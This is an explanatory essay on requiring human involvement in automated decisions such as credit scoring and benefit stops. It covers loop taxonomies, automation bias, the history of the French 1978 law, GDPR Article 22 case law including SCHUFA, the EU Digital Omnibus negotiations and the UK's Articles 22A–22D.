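# Requiring Human Involvement in Automated Decisions and Governing Automated Systems

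## What does it mean to require a human in an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an action that a computer system makes or largely determines from data. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for benefits. Police forces and armies use them too. A growing body of law requires a person to take part in the decision or be available to review it. How much protection this gives depends heavily on where in the process the person is involved.

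Suppose a woman applies online to her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank runs her application through a scoring system bought from a software company. The company is the provider, the organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions. The system uses her income, debts and repayment record to estimate the probability that she will default, which is 9%. The bank lends only when the estimate is below 8%, so the system refuses her, and she gets an email a few seconds later without anyone at the bank having seen her application.

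The bank could instead have used the same software to show the 9% to a loan officer and let him decide. The software would then be decision support, a system that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. If the officer saw the 9% and lent her the money anyway, that would be an override, a person's decision to depart from the system's output.

### Where a person could stand

Somebody chose the 8% cutoff. Suppose the bank earns €4 on every €100 it lends to a customer who repays, and loses €46 on every €100 it lends to one who defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank expects to make 4(1 − *p*) − 46*p* euros per €100, so it breaks even at *p* = 0.08. On this applicant's €10,000 loan, it would expect to lose €50. But a bank that wants to grow, or that minds turning away people who would have repaid, will set the cutoff higher. Somebody also has to decide whether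 the model uses the applicant's postcode. Whoever sets these rules decides thousands of cases without looking at any of them.

Further along, the bank could hold every application until an officer approves the result. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, where no decision takes effect until a person acts on it.

The bank could instead let the system send out its own decisions while an employee watches a dashboard and can step in. This arrangement is called a human on the loop. Suppose refusals triple one morning because a software update makes the system read monthly salaries as annual ones. No single refusal looks odd, but the employee sees the jump and halts the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats live supervision as potentially the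 most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still intervene before the output does any harm.

A person could also become involved after the refusal, when the applicant complains and an officer reopens her file. EU law already takes this approach for online platforms, which may remove a post automatically but must involve qualified staff when the user complains. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, who describe this rule in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), doubt that review at this stage can always undo the damage. A later approval may not help the loan applicant, for example, if she needed the money by Friday.

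Last, an auditor could look at totals instead of individual files, to check, for example, whether the bank refuses people from one district more often than people from another with the same incomes and debts. That sort of pattern is very hard to see in a single case. The audit may lead the bank to change the model, but it doesn't help the woman the bank refused in March unless the bank also reviews old cases.

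### A gate and a switch

People use the spatial metaphors "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In machine-learning research, a "human in the loop" may be someone who labels training examples. Schwemer and Koivisto use the phrase for any process in which human involvement is an important part, including appeals. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial terms with the causal question of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person.

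They call the person's role constitutive, and compare it to a gate, if no decision can be produced without the person. They call it corrective, and compare it to a switch, if decisions are produced without the person acting but the person could have prevented or changed them. They reserve "in the loop" for the constitutive role and "on the loop" for the corrective one.

Requiring a person's approval and allowing a person's veto can look identical on a screen. At one bank, each refusal waits in an officer's queue until she approves it. At a second bank, each refusal waits in the queue until five o'clock and then goes out unless the officer has stopped it. If both officers go home sick, the first bank's applicants hear nothing, while the second bank's applicants all get their refusals on time. A well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, places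 these arrangements next to each other as levels 5 and 6, as if the second were just a little more automated. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two levels, and the example of the sick officers seems to support them.

They then sort the corrective roles by time. Someone watching the dashboard can stop a particular refusal before it takes effect, and is the only one of the three who can help the current applicant. The auditor acts later and changes only the system's future behavior. The person who sets the cut-off acts in advance. She counts as exercising control only if she can revisit the rule after seeing how the system behaves with it; otherwise, her choice is ordinary design.

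The appeal doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the officer who hears it changes one particular decision after it has taken effect. It is probably best to treat the appeal as a separate process with its own gate. The taxonomy allows this, since Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on which process is being described. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route by itself, so the same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. A bank could likewise require an officer's approval for loans above €50,000 and have her only monitor the smaller ones.

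On the causal account, a person who monitors an automated system but never intervenes makes no difference to its decisions. Her value lies in what she would have done if something had gone wrong. This is hard to check, because a year without interventions could mean either that the system is excellent or that she has stopped looking.

### In the loop without overseeing anything

Human oversight is the supervision of a running system by people who can understand, correct and stop it. A gate doesn't guarantee such supervision. Suppose the officer at the first bank gets 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves her 90 seconds for each. She sees the score and a button, but nobody has told her how the system calculates the score, and she has to write a justification only when she disagrees with it. She is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no refusal leaves the bank without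 her, but she isn't overseeing the system.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whose preparation and position allow her to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They also hold that oversight is corrective by definition. An officer who both approves each case and oversees the system therefore has two conflicting jobs, because as approver she is part of the process she is meant to check. This view is partly a stipulation, since they say openly that they are proposing a usage rather than surveying existing ones. Many people would say that an officer who reads every file carefully and refuses to sign the bad ones is overseeing the system perfectly well. The choice of usage matters little, because on either one the applicant is protected by what the officer knows and has the power to do, and requiring her to click gives her neither the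 knowledge nor the power.

The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements of this kind. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since officers would also follow a tool whose assessments they had checked and found sensible. The EDPS's argument about incentives is stronger. An operator may hesitate to override a recommendation for fear of the consequences if the system later turns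 out to have been right. The EDPS advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated and to supervise it accordingly.

Even a diligent officer with plenty of time can be a poor check. After ten years of reading scores alongside files, she may have come to assess applicants the way the model scores them. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether she could have formed the same judgment by independent means. If she couldn't, her judgment depends on the system, and the bank learns little from her agreement with it. Since a bank often has nobody else who could do her job, they recommend adding a second layer of oversight, in which someone independent, the auditor in the loan example, looks at patterns across many decisions.

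### Where the legal idea came from

The rule against leaving decisions to computers is older than most of the systems it now covers. In early 1974 the French press reported on SAFARI, a plan to link all public files through a single identifier for each person, and after the uproar the government appointed a commission. In its 1975 report, the Commission Informatique et libertés found few actual violations of liberty and worried mostly about the future. It accepted that a computer could prepare a decision, provided that a person really exercised judgment before taking it. In one of its examples, a lender refuses a business owner credit because of a program the owner doesn't know, running on data he couldn't check.

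*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reports that the French government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, and that parliament extended it to private decisions. In the official English translation of the resulting law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), no governmental or private decision that appraises human conduct may rest solely on an automatic profile of the person. The rule for courts omits the word "solely", so a judge could not rely on such a profile even in part. The law also gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them.

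Very few countries copied the French before the European Commission took up the idea in 1990. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's fear that powerful institutions would judge people on their "data shadow" alone, and its later worry that officials would give too much weight to results that merely looked objective. The directive of 1995 then obliged every member state to grant a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Bygrave argues that a decision can be "solely" automated even though it bears a person's name, if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that replaced the directive, dropped the reference to personal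 aspects and added a right to obtain human intervention where a contract or the person's consent permits full automation. In 2014 the European Parliament had wanted to cover profiling decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing as well, which might have included the officer with her 90 seconds, but the final text says only "solely".

### Control over a decision and control over those who run the system

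Whether a person controls the decision about one applicant is a separate question from whether anyone controls the bank and the software company. They chose the model and the cut-off, and the bank also decided how long its officer gets for each file. If the company sells the same model to forty banks, a flaw in it will turn the same people away from all forty, and a conscientious officer at one bank can help only the applicants in her own queue. Dealing with the flaw itself requires institutional oversight, in which public bodies, courts or auditors control whether and how a system is used.

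The Commission Informatique et libertés observed in 1975 that the official nominally responsible for a decision usually can't analyze the model and can challenge it only with common sense, so the specialists who built the model end up with much of the power. It also thought that computing, being expensive and obscure, served the powerful first and made it easier to concentrate power.

The law that followed worked on both levels. It gave individuals rights and created an independent regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which still exists. Under the final text of the bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), public bodies generally had to obtain the CNIL's reasoned opinion before they processed personal data by computer. They could override an unfavourable opinion only by a decree that the Conseil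 d'État, France's highest administrative court, had endorsed. The CNIL could inspect sites, and neither ministers nor company directors could refuse it. Before they began processing, private firms only had to declare that it met the law's requirements and wait for a receipt, which the CNIL had to issue without delay. So soon after SAFARI, legislators seem to have feared the state's files more than those of companies.

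## Why should a person have to decide at all?

Some arguments for requiring a person to decide apply only where people decide better than machines. Other arguments concern what an agency or company owes someone it is about to harm, and these could hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Legislators have seldom made clear which kind they rely on. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found that no jurisdiction had given a clear justification for such a right.

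An invented benefits case helps to compare the arguments. A man receives housing benefit on condition that he attends a monthly interview, and the agency stops the payment if he misses one without good cause. He misses the March interview. The agency's software checks hospital admissions, transport strikes and his attendance record, finds no good cause and stops the payment. He was absent because he had found his neighbour lying on the stairs and waited with her for the ambulance. The hospital has a record only of her, and the agency's form has no box for a sick neighbour.

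The software is otherwise good. It handles 10,000 missed interviews each year and gets 400 wrong, while the caseworkers who used to do the job got 1,000 wrong.

### If people decide better

The most familiar argument is that machines make mistakes and a person would catch some of them. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

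Other mistakes affect everyone in the same position. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron describes how programmers change the rules of public programmes when they translate those rules into code, as happened with Colorado's benefits system. The programmers may not mean to make policy, but the public never gets to see or debate the new rule. A caseworker who knew the original rule might notice that the computer was applying a different one.

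This argument also assumes that the person removes more mistakes than she adds, which is a strong assumption. If the agency in the example went back to caseworkers, it would make 600 more wrong decisions a year, and there is evidence of similar gaps from American bail hearings.

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' decisions with a machine-learning algorithm's predictions. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done at home. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can tell from the data which of them was right. The researchers got around this in part by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases to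 judges. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the behavior of those the lenient judges release gives some idea of how the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

In one simulation, when an algorithm jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime.

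These are the most favourable figures from a simulation, and no court ran the policy. Judges may also have aims other than reducing overall crime, such as preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could improve on both of these as well. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole gap to judges' other aims. The study is weaker evidence about judges who get an algorithm's advice, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in their setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

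People are also inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. One study he cites found that a defendant could get six more months if assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. The variation doesn't prove that the new sentences were worse on average, since the old guidelines could have been consistently wrong. But if a defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets, it's hard to see how he benefits from having a person decide.

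A better argument for having a person decide is that nobody who writes rules can foresee every case. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who talks to the student may learn that he is looking after his siblings, and can then extend his deadlines. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a related argument about people whom a general rule doesn't fit.

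Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. Machine learning works by generalizing from earlier cases. More data might improve the generalizations, but the system would still rely on them to decide each case.

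This kind of justice can conflict with consistency. If one caseworker excuses the man and another refuses a woman who had waited with a stranger, the woman has a fair complaint. If the agency then makes all its caseworkers follow the first decision, it has written a new rule. Binns also worries about who gets human attention. If an agency sent only borderline cases to a caseworker, for example, a claimant with a clear-cut score and an unusual excuse would never meet one.

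Huq replies that unusual facts often make no legal difference. If the law said that two missed interviews end the benefit, with no exceptions, a caseworker could listen to the story about the neighbour and still have to stop the payment. The man's excuse matters only because the law in this example says "without good cause". Huq is right about that, but an agency's software can influence which rules it chooses. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, technology staff talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. The agency in this example could drop "good cause" because software handles it badly, and then say that nobody needs to hear excuses.

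### If the machine decides better

Even if the software improved until it judged even unusual excuses better than the caseworkers, the man might still object to having a machine judge him. Taking away someone's rent money is serious, and many people feel that whoever does it should be able to understand what losing a home is like. A machine that only predicts the right answer doesn't meet that condition, however accurate it is.

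In criminal justice, people often express this objection as a right to be treated as an individual. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that predictive tools infringe this right, and that making them fairer or more accurate wouldn't change that. Dancy (2026) notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise an offender's risk score, so the tools may treat people as predestined to commit crime. These are serious objections to punishing people on the basis of statistics, but they aren't specific to machines, since a parole officer who ticks off the same risk factors on paper treats the offender in much the same way.

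Huq thinks a decision by a machine may even be more dignified for the claimant than one by a person. In a busy benefits office, a hurried stranger may go through a claimant's failings and perhaps take a dislike to him. Huq mentions a therapy chatbot, Woebot, that people find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Claimants' preferences probably differ a good deal, which suggests letting each one choose between a person and a machine.

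However, a free choice is difficult to arrange when one side is desperate. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by a utilitarian calculation. If the agency paid claimants a week earlier for waiving the right to a human decision, those closest to eviction would sign first. This is a good reason to ban such offers, but it seems a much weaker reason to force a human hearing on someone who would rather not have one.

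A person can also answer for the decision. A caseworker can explain why she stopped the payment and face consequences if she had no good reason. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so a victim can't hold it liable. They add that liability serves to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and a machine can't pay damages or be deterred by the prospect of paying them.

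It doesn't follow that a person must decide every case. The man can sue the agency, and the agency can discipline the manager who approved the software. Having a caseworker sign each decision may even make things worse if she takes the blame for a result she couldn't have prevented.

A duty to give reasons has a similar gap. Huq observes that public bodies often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that automated decisions have reasons behind them, since designers choose the data and the goal in advance. But the designers' reasons explain only why the software checks hospital admissions. None of the designers thought about someone waiting with a sick neighbour, so their reasons can't explain why that is no excuse.

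Putting a person in charge may not produce an explanation either. Citron found that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. A caseworker who had to defend one of those decisions could only have guessed at the reasons for it. Requiring the agency to keep such records would probably help people who want reasons more than requiring a person to sign off on each decision.

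### Being able to answer back

The man probably cares less about who made the decision than about whether he can get it changed. American law has long protected this interest. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), which Bellovin discusses in *Contestability*, the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and that timing matters a great deal to someone who pays rent every month.

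*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to contest AI decisions that builds on this tradition and also covers private companies. At the time, American proposals mostly relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems and largely ignored the individual. The GDPR already included a right to contest some automated decisions, but regulators had given little guidance on what it required of companies.

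They classify contestation schemes along two axes. The first runs from precise rules to open standards. A precise rule might give the man 30 days to object and the agency ten days to answer, while an open standard might guarantee him only an "effective" way to object. The second runs from procedure to substance. A purely procedural right would give him a hearing, and a substantive one would also specify what he has to show to win, for instance that he was dealing with a medical emergency.

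A hearing does him little good if he doesn't know that the software went wrong by searching the hospital's records only under his own name. Citron argues that inadequate notice discourages some people from asking for a hearing and makes the hearings that do take place much less useful. Hearing officers also tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert could explain the software's logic to them, but experts are expensive, and the legal test for requiring extra procedure counts its cost against it.

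That test comes from the Supreme Court case Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), and it weighs the benefit of an additional safeguard against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge €40,000 to examine the software, and the man stands to lose €500 a month for three months. Spending €40,000 to protect €1,500 is hard to justify for his case alone. But the software also misses parents who took a child to hospital, because it searches only under the claimant's own name. If the flaw costs 100 claimants €1,500 each, they lose €150,000 in total, and their losses exceed the expert's fee from the 27th claimant on. Citron criticizes the test as badly suited to comparing a large one-off cost with a benefit that accumulates over many cases.

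### Better machines instead of human review

Huq would spend money on the software rather than on human review. He argues that because people design every automated system, a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to have a person review the case after the machine has classified the individual. He doubts that such review would reduce mistakes overall. He also quotes Judge Henry Friendly's point that every additional safeguard uses limited resources, so at some point the benefit of adding another no longer justifies the resources it takes.

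Appeals are a compromise, because the agency would need a person only for claimants who object. But some of those claimants will falsely say they have a good excuse. Suppose that 200 of the software's 400 mistakes are payments it wrongly stopped, and that 500 people appeal, 150 of them with a genuine excuse. The officer accepts 80% of the genuine excuses and 20% of the false ones. She corrects 120 mistakes and makes 70 new ones, so the total falls from 400 to 350. If each hearing takes two hours, the appeals take 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of one officer's time.

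The result depends heavily on who appeals. Huq expects money, education and social class to influence who appeals more than having a good case does. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the similar example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If only 50 of the 500 people who appeal have a genuine excuse, the same officer corrects 40 mistakes and makes 90, and the total number of mistakes rises to 450.

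So the appeal may well increase the number of mistakes. It could still do more good than harm, because the mistakes aren't equally bad. If wrongly stopping someone's rent money is three times as bad as wrongly paying it, correcting 40 wrongful stops outweighs making 90 wrongful payments. Huq points out that criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions, but the reasonable doubt standard also shows that the law accepts several wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. He is right, though, that wrongful payments can do harm too, since the money might have gone to another family in need.

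Preferring human judgment can also seriously harm people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual performance standards, and people could enforce the right through litigation and regulation. He also doubts that individual rights do much about the power of large organizations, because scattered claimants seldom have the means to act together. Citron makes part of this argument for institutional oversight too. She wants better notice and hearings, but she also wants systematic quality control to take over some of the work that hearings no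 longer do well.

Huq's opponents can accept most of this and still want the appeal. Kaminski and Urban present the right to contest as an addition to system-wide regulation. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run. In the benefits example, an auditor who had only the agency's records would count the man's absence as unexcused and the software's decision as correct. She would have to talk to him to discover the mistake, as happens at an appeal. Once he has explained about the hospital records, the agency can also fix the problem for the parents. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose systemic problems, but he thinks better testing will probably make these reviews unnecessary over time. That seems plausible for common errors, but much less so for excuses that nobody has recorded.

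Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, so even on his account a person should probably decide this man's case. Whether waiting with a sick neighbour is a good reason to miss an interview is a judgment about what the agency can reasonably expect of people, not a prediction.

But he based that limit on what machines could do in 2020. A language model can now read the man's letter, ask him when the ambulance came, and write a reasoned opinion on whether he had good cause. Schwemer and Koivisto, in their Verfassungsblog post, warn against trusting people merely because their flaws are familiar. If language models come to judge excuses more reliably than caseworkers do, the argument from discretion will be much weaker in practice. The man will still need a way to contest the decision, but whether a person must hear him will depend mostly on dignity and on who should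 answer for the result, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed about every error rate.

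## When may a machine decide alone under European and British law?

The EU and the UK both let people contest significant decisions that a machine has made alone, but they differ on when a machine may make them. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions unless one of three exceptions applies. The UK kept that article when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it switched to a rule that allows most of these decisions if the organisation offers certain safeguards.

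### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision only if it is based "solely" on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It therefore doesn't cover a loan decision if an officer reads the file and makes up his own mind, even if software prepared nearly everything he reads. A token signature from the officer isn't enough to exempt the decision.

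A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an agency stops a housing benefit or refuses a visa. "Similarly significant" is a vaguer phrase, which the UK has kept. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts an automatic refusal of online credit as similarly significant, but usually not a video service's recommendations. The same kind of decision can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. If an organisation can't reliably tell who will be significantly affected, the ICO advises it to give everyone the safeguards.

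The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article's wording had left this unclear, because a "right not to be subject" to such decisions could mean that people have to object first.

The first exception covers decisions necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person. The second covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, and the third covers decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, tighter conditions govern the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

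For a bank, the contract exception matters most, and whether it applies depends on what "necessary" means. The EU's data protection authorities took a fairly strict view in guidelines adopted in 2018, which say that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. But the authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to draw up the shortlist.

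If a loan application takes an officer 12 minutes, a small bank with 200 applications a day needs 40 hours of work, or six officers. A large online bank with 20,000 a day needs more than 500 officers. On the strict view, the large bank has a decent argument that it must automate and the small bank has a poor one, although applicants to both have equal reason to want a hearing.

Consent must be freely given. If the bank refuses to consider anyone who won't consent, it will struggle to show that applicants had a real choice.

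A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In practice, she should be able to reach someone with the power to change the result and explain, for example, that she has started a better-paid job since the bank last updated its records. That person doesn't have to approve the loan. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

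All these rights apply only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. If the bank hires an officer who does a real but mediocre job of reviewing applications, Article 22 no longer applies and the applicant loses her right under it to have a person review the decision. She may well have been better off with an automated decision that she could appeal.

### When another company calculates the score

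Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency. Until 2023 it was unclear whether the agency made any decision, since it only supplied the score.

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, supplied negative information about a loan applicant, known in court papers as OQ, and a lender then refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. The agency disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

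In its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and the agency that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

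Suppose the bank considering the woman's request for €10,000 now buys its 9% estimate of her default risk from an agency. If the bank's computer refuses everyone above 8%, both the score and the refusal are automated decisions. If an officer signs the refusals but almost always follows the score, the agency is still making an automated decision, so Article 22 still applies to the agency. But if the officer also studies payslips and regularly lends to people above 8%, the score is probably only one piece of evidence and the ban doesn't apply.

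The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is unclear how the test applies to an officer who departs from the score in somewhere between one and thirty cases out of a hundred. The test is also awkward for the agency because it depends on how its customers behave. The same 9% score could count as a decision or as mere information, depending on which bank buys it. An agency can ask its customers to promise not to rely too heavily on the score, but it can't easily check whether they keep the promise.

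Once the score counts as a decision, the agency needs its own exception. It has no contract with the applicant, but it might still use the contract exception, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller (an organisation that determines how and why personal data are used), and the bank is one. The agency would have to show that automated scoring was necessary for the loan. Germany also had a statutory provision on scoring, but the Court expressed serious doubts about its compatibility with the GDPR and left the German court to examine it.

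The applicant may also have to deal with two organisations. If the agency has recorded a debt that she has already repaid, someone there can delete it and bring her estimate down to 7%, but only the bank can reopen the application. An EU directive on consumer credit gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the lender's credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so the lender can't remove these rights by adding an officer to the process. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

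### What the agency has to explain

To help people contest automated decisions, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when Article 22 applies. This is partly why it mattered whether SCHUFA had made a decision.

In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court explained what the phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

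In the loan example, the agency could tell the woman that its model counted €6,000 of card debt and a missed payment in 2024, and that without the missed payment her estimate would have been 7%. If she never missed a payment, she would then know what to dispute. The bank also needs to tell her that its cutoff is 8%, because the agency may not know it.

The explanation will help her less if the missed payment is real but the model gives it too much weight. To show that, she would need data on many other borrowers, which neither the agency nor the bank will give her, so an auditor or a regulator has to find that kind of mistake.

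Dun & Bradstreet Austria also relied on trade secrecy. The Court accepted that companies may have secrets to protect, but it required the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

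In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. It would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. More importantly, the contract exception would have applied even if a person could have made the decision. The small bank with 200 applications a day could then have automated all of them without having to explain why it didn't hire six officers.

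The Commission presented this as a clarification, but European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, warned in a February position paper that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards (EDRi, 2026). Both views are partly right. A person can decide almost any loan application, so if "necessary" means that only a machine could do the job, the contract exception is nearly useless to lenders. But if the availability of a person is irrelevant, almost any lender would seem to qualify.

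The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The first compromise text, from February 2026, left Article 22 unchanged, and in March EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) as a step in the right direction. A milder version of the change returned in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note by the country then chairing the talks, the new text kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The looser reading of "necessary" moved to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still had that recital, under which a company may automate a decision even if a person could also have made it.

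Supporters of reform weren't happy with this approach either. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had largely ended up in recitals and regulators' guidance, which aren't binding in the way an article is. That is generally right, but this recital could matter a lot, because the GDPR doesn't define "necessary" and courts often look to recitals when a word has two plausible meanings. A recital that openly favours one of them may give lenders most of what the Commission wanted.

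None of this is law yet. The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations between the institutions could start, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counted more than 1,000 amendments there. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped in November that this would happen in the first quarter of 2027. An adviser to one of the Parliament's members expected it to take longer than the usual target of February, according to Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Until the institutions agree, lenders in the EU have to work with the existing Article 22 and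 the two judgments.

### The British rule

The UK went much further than the Commission had proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A company no longer needs the contract, law or consent exception to automate a significant decision. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but that can be its own legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them.

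Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The bank can't avoid this definition by pointing out that a person chose the 8% cutoff. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, doesn't make a decision. A system that estimates that a particular woman has a 9% chance of defaulting is different because it evaluates her.

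Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are close to the European rights, and they apply to every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever the reason for automating it.

Article 22B keeps the old ban only for decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may automate these decisions with the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and in either case there must also be a substantial public interest that the law recognises. A lender whose model reads bank statements therefore has to be careful if the model treats payments to a cancer clinic as a sign of poor health. A model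 that uses only postcodes probably falls outside the ban, even if the postcodes correlate closely with ethnicity, though discrimination law may still apply.

A second restriction is that an organisation can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for significant decisions that are solely automated. These interests are a new list of public-interest purposes, such as detecting crime, for which an organisation can otherwise use data without first weighing the effect on the people concerned. A bank that wants its software to freeze accounts on suspicion of fraud, for example, needs another lawful basis. If it relies on ordinary legitimate interests, it must consider how a freeze would affect its customers.

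The European rule also still applies to some British companies. A company that offers loans to people in Ireland, for example, has to follow the EU's GDPR for those applicants.

The British rule is less clear for an agency that sells scores. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts can take it into account but don't have to follow it. Under Article 22A, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision, and organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If the officer merely copies the score, the bank is probably responsible for an automated decision. British courts have yet to decide whether the agency has made one too.

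### Which rule protects people better?

The best argument for the British model is that it regulates whether applicants can get a bad decision changed, which is what matters to most of them. The European ban treats the absence of a person as the danger. But in the American bail research, human judges did much worse than the algorithm, and a rule that pushes banks back towards loan officers could easily produce more wrong refusals. The ban also gives companies a reason to add a person for appearances. The UK hasn't removed that incentive, since its safeguards also stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. But complying with the safeguards costs a bank less than giving up automation, so it has less to gain from token human involvement.

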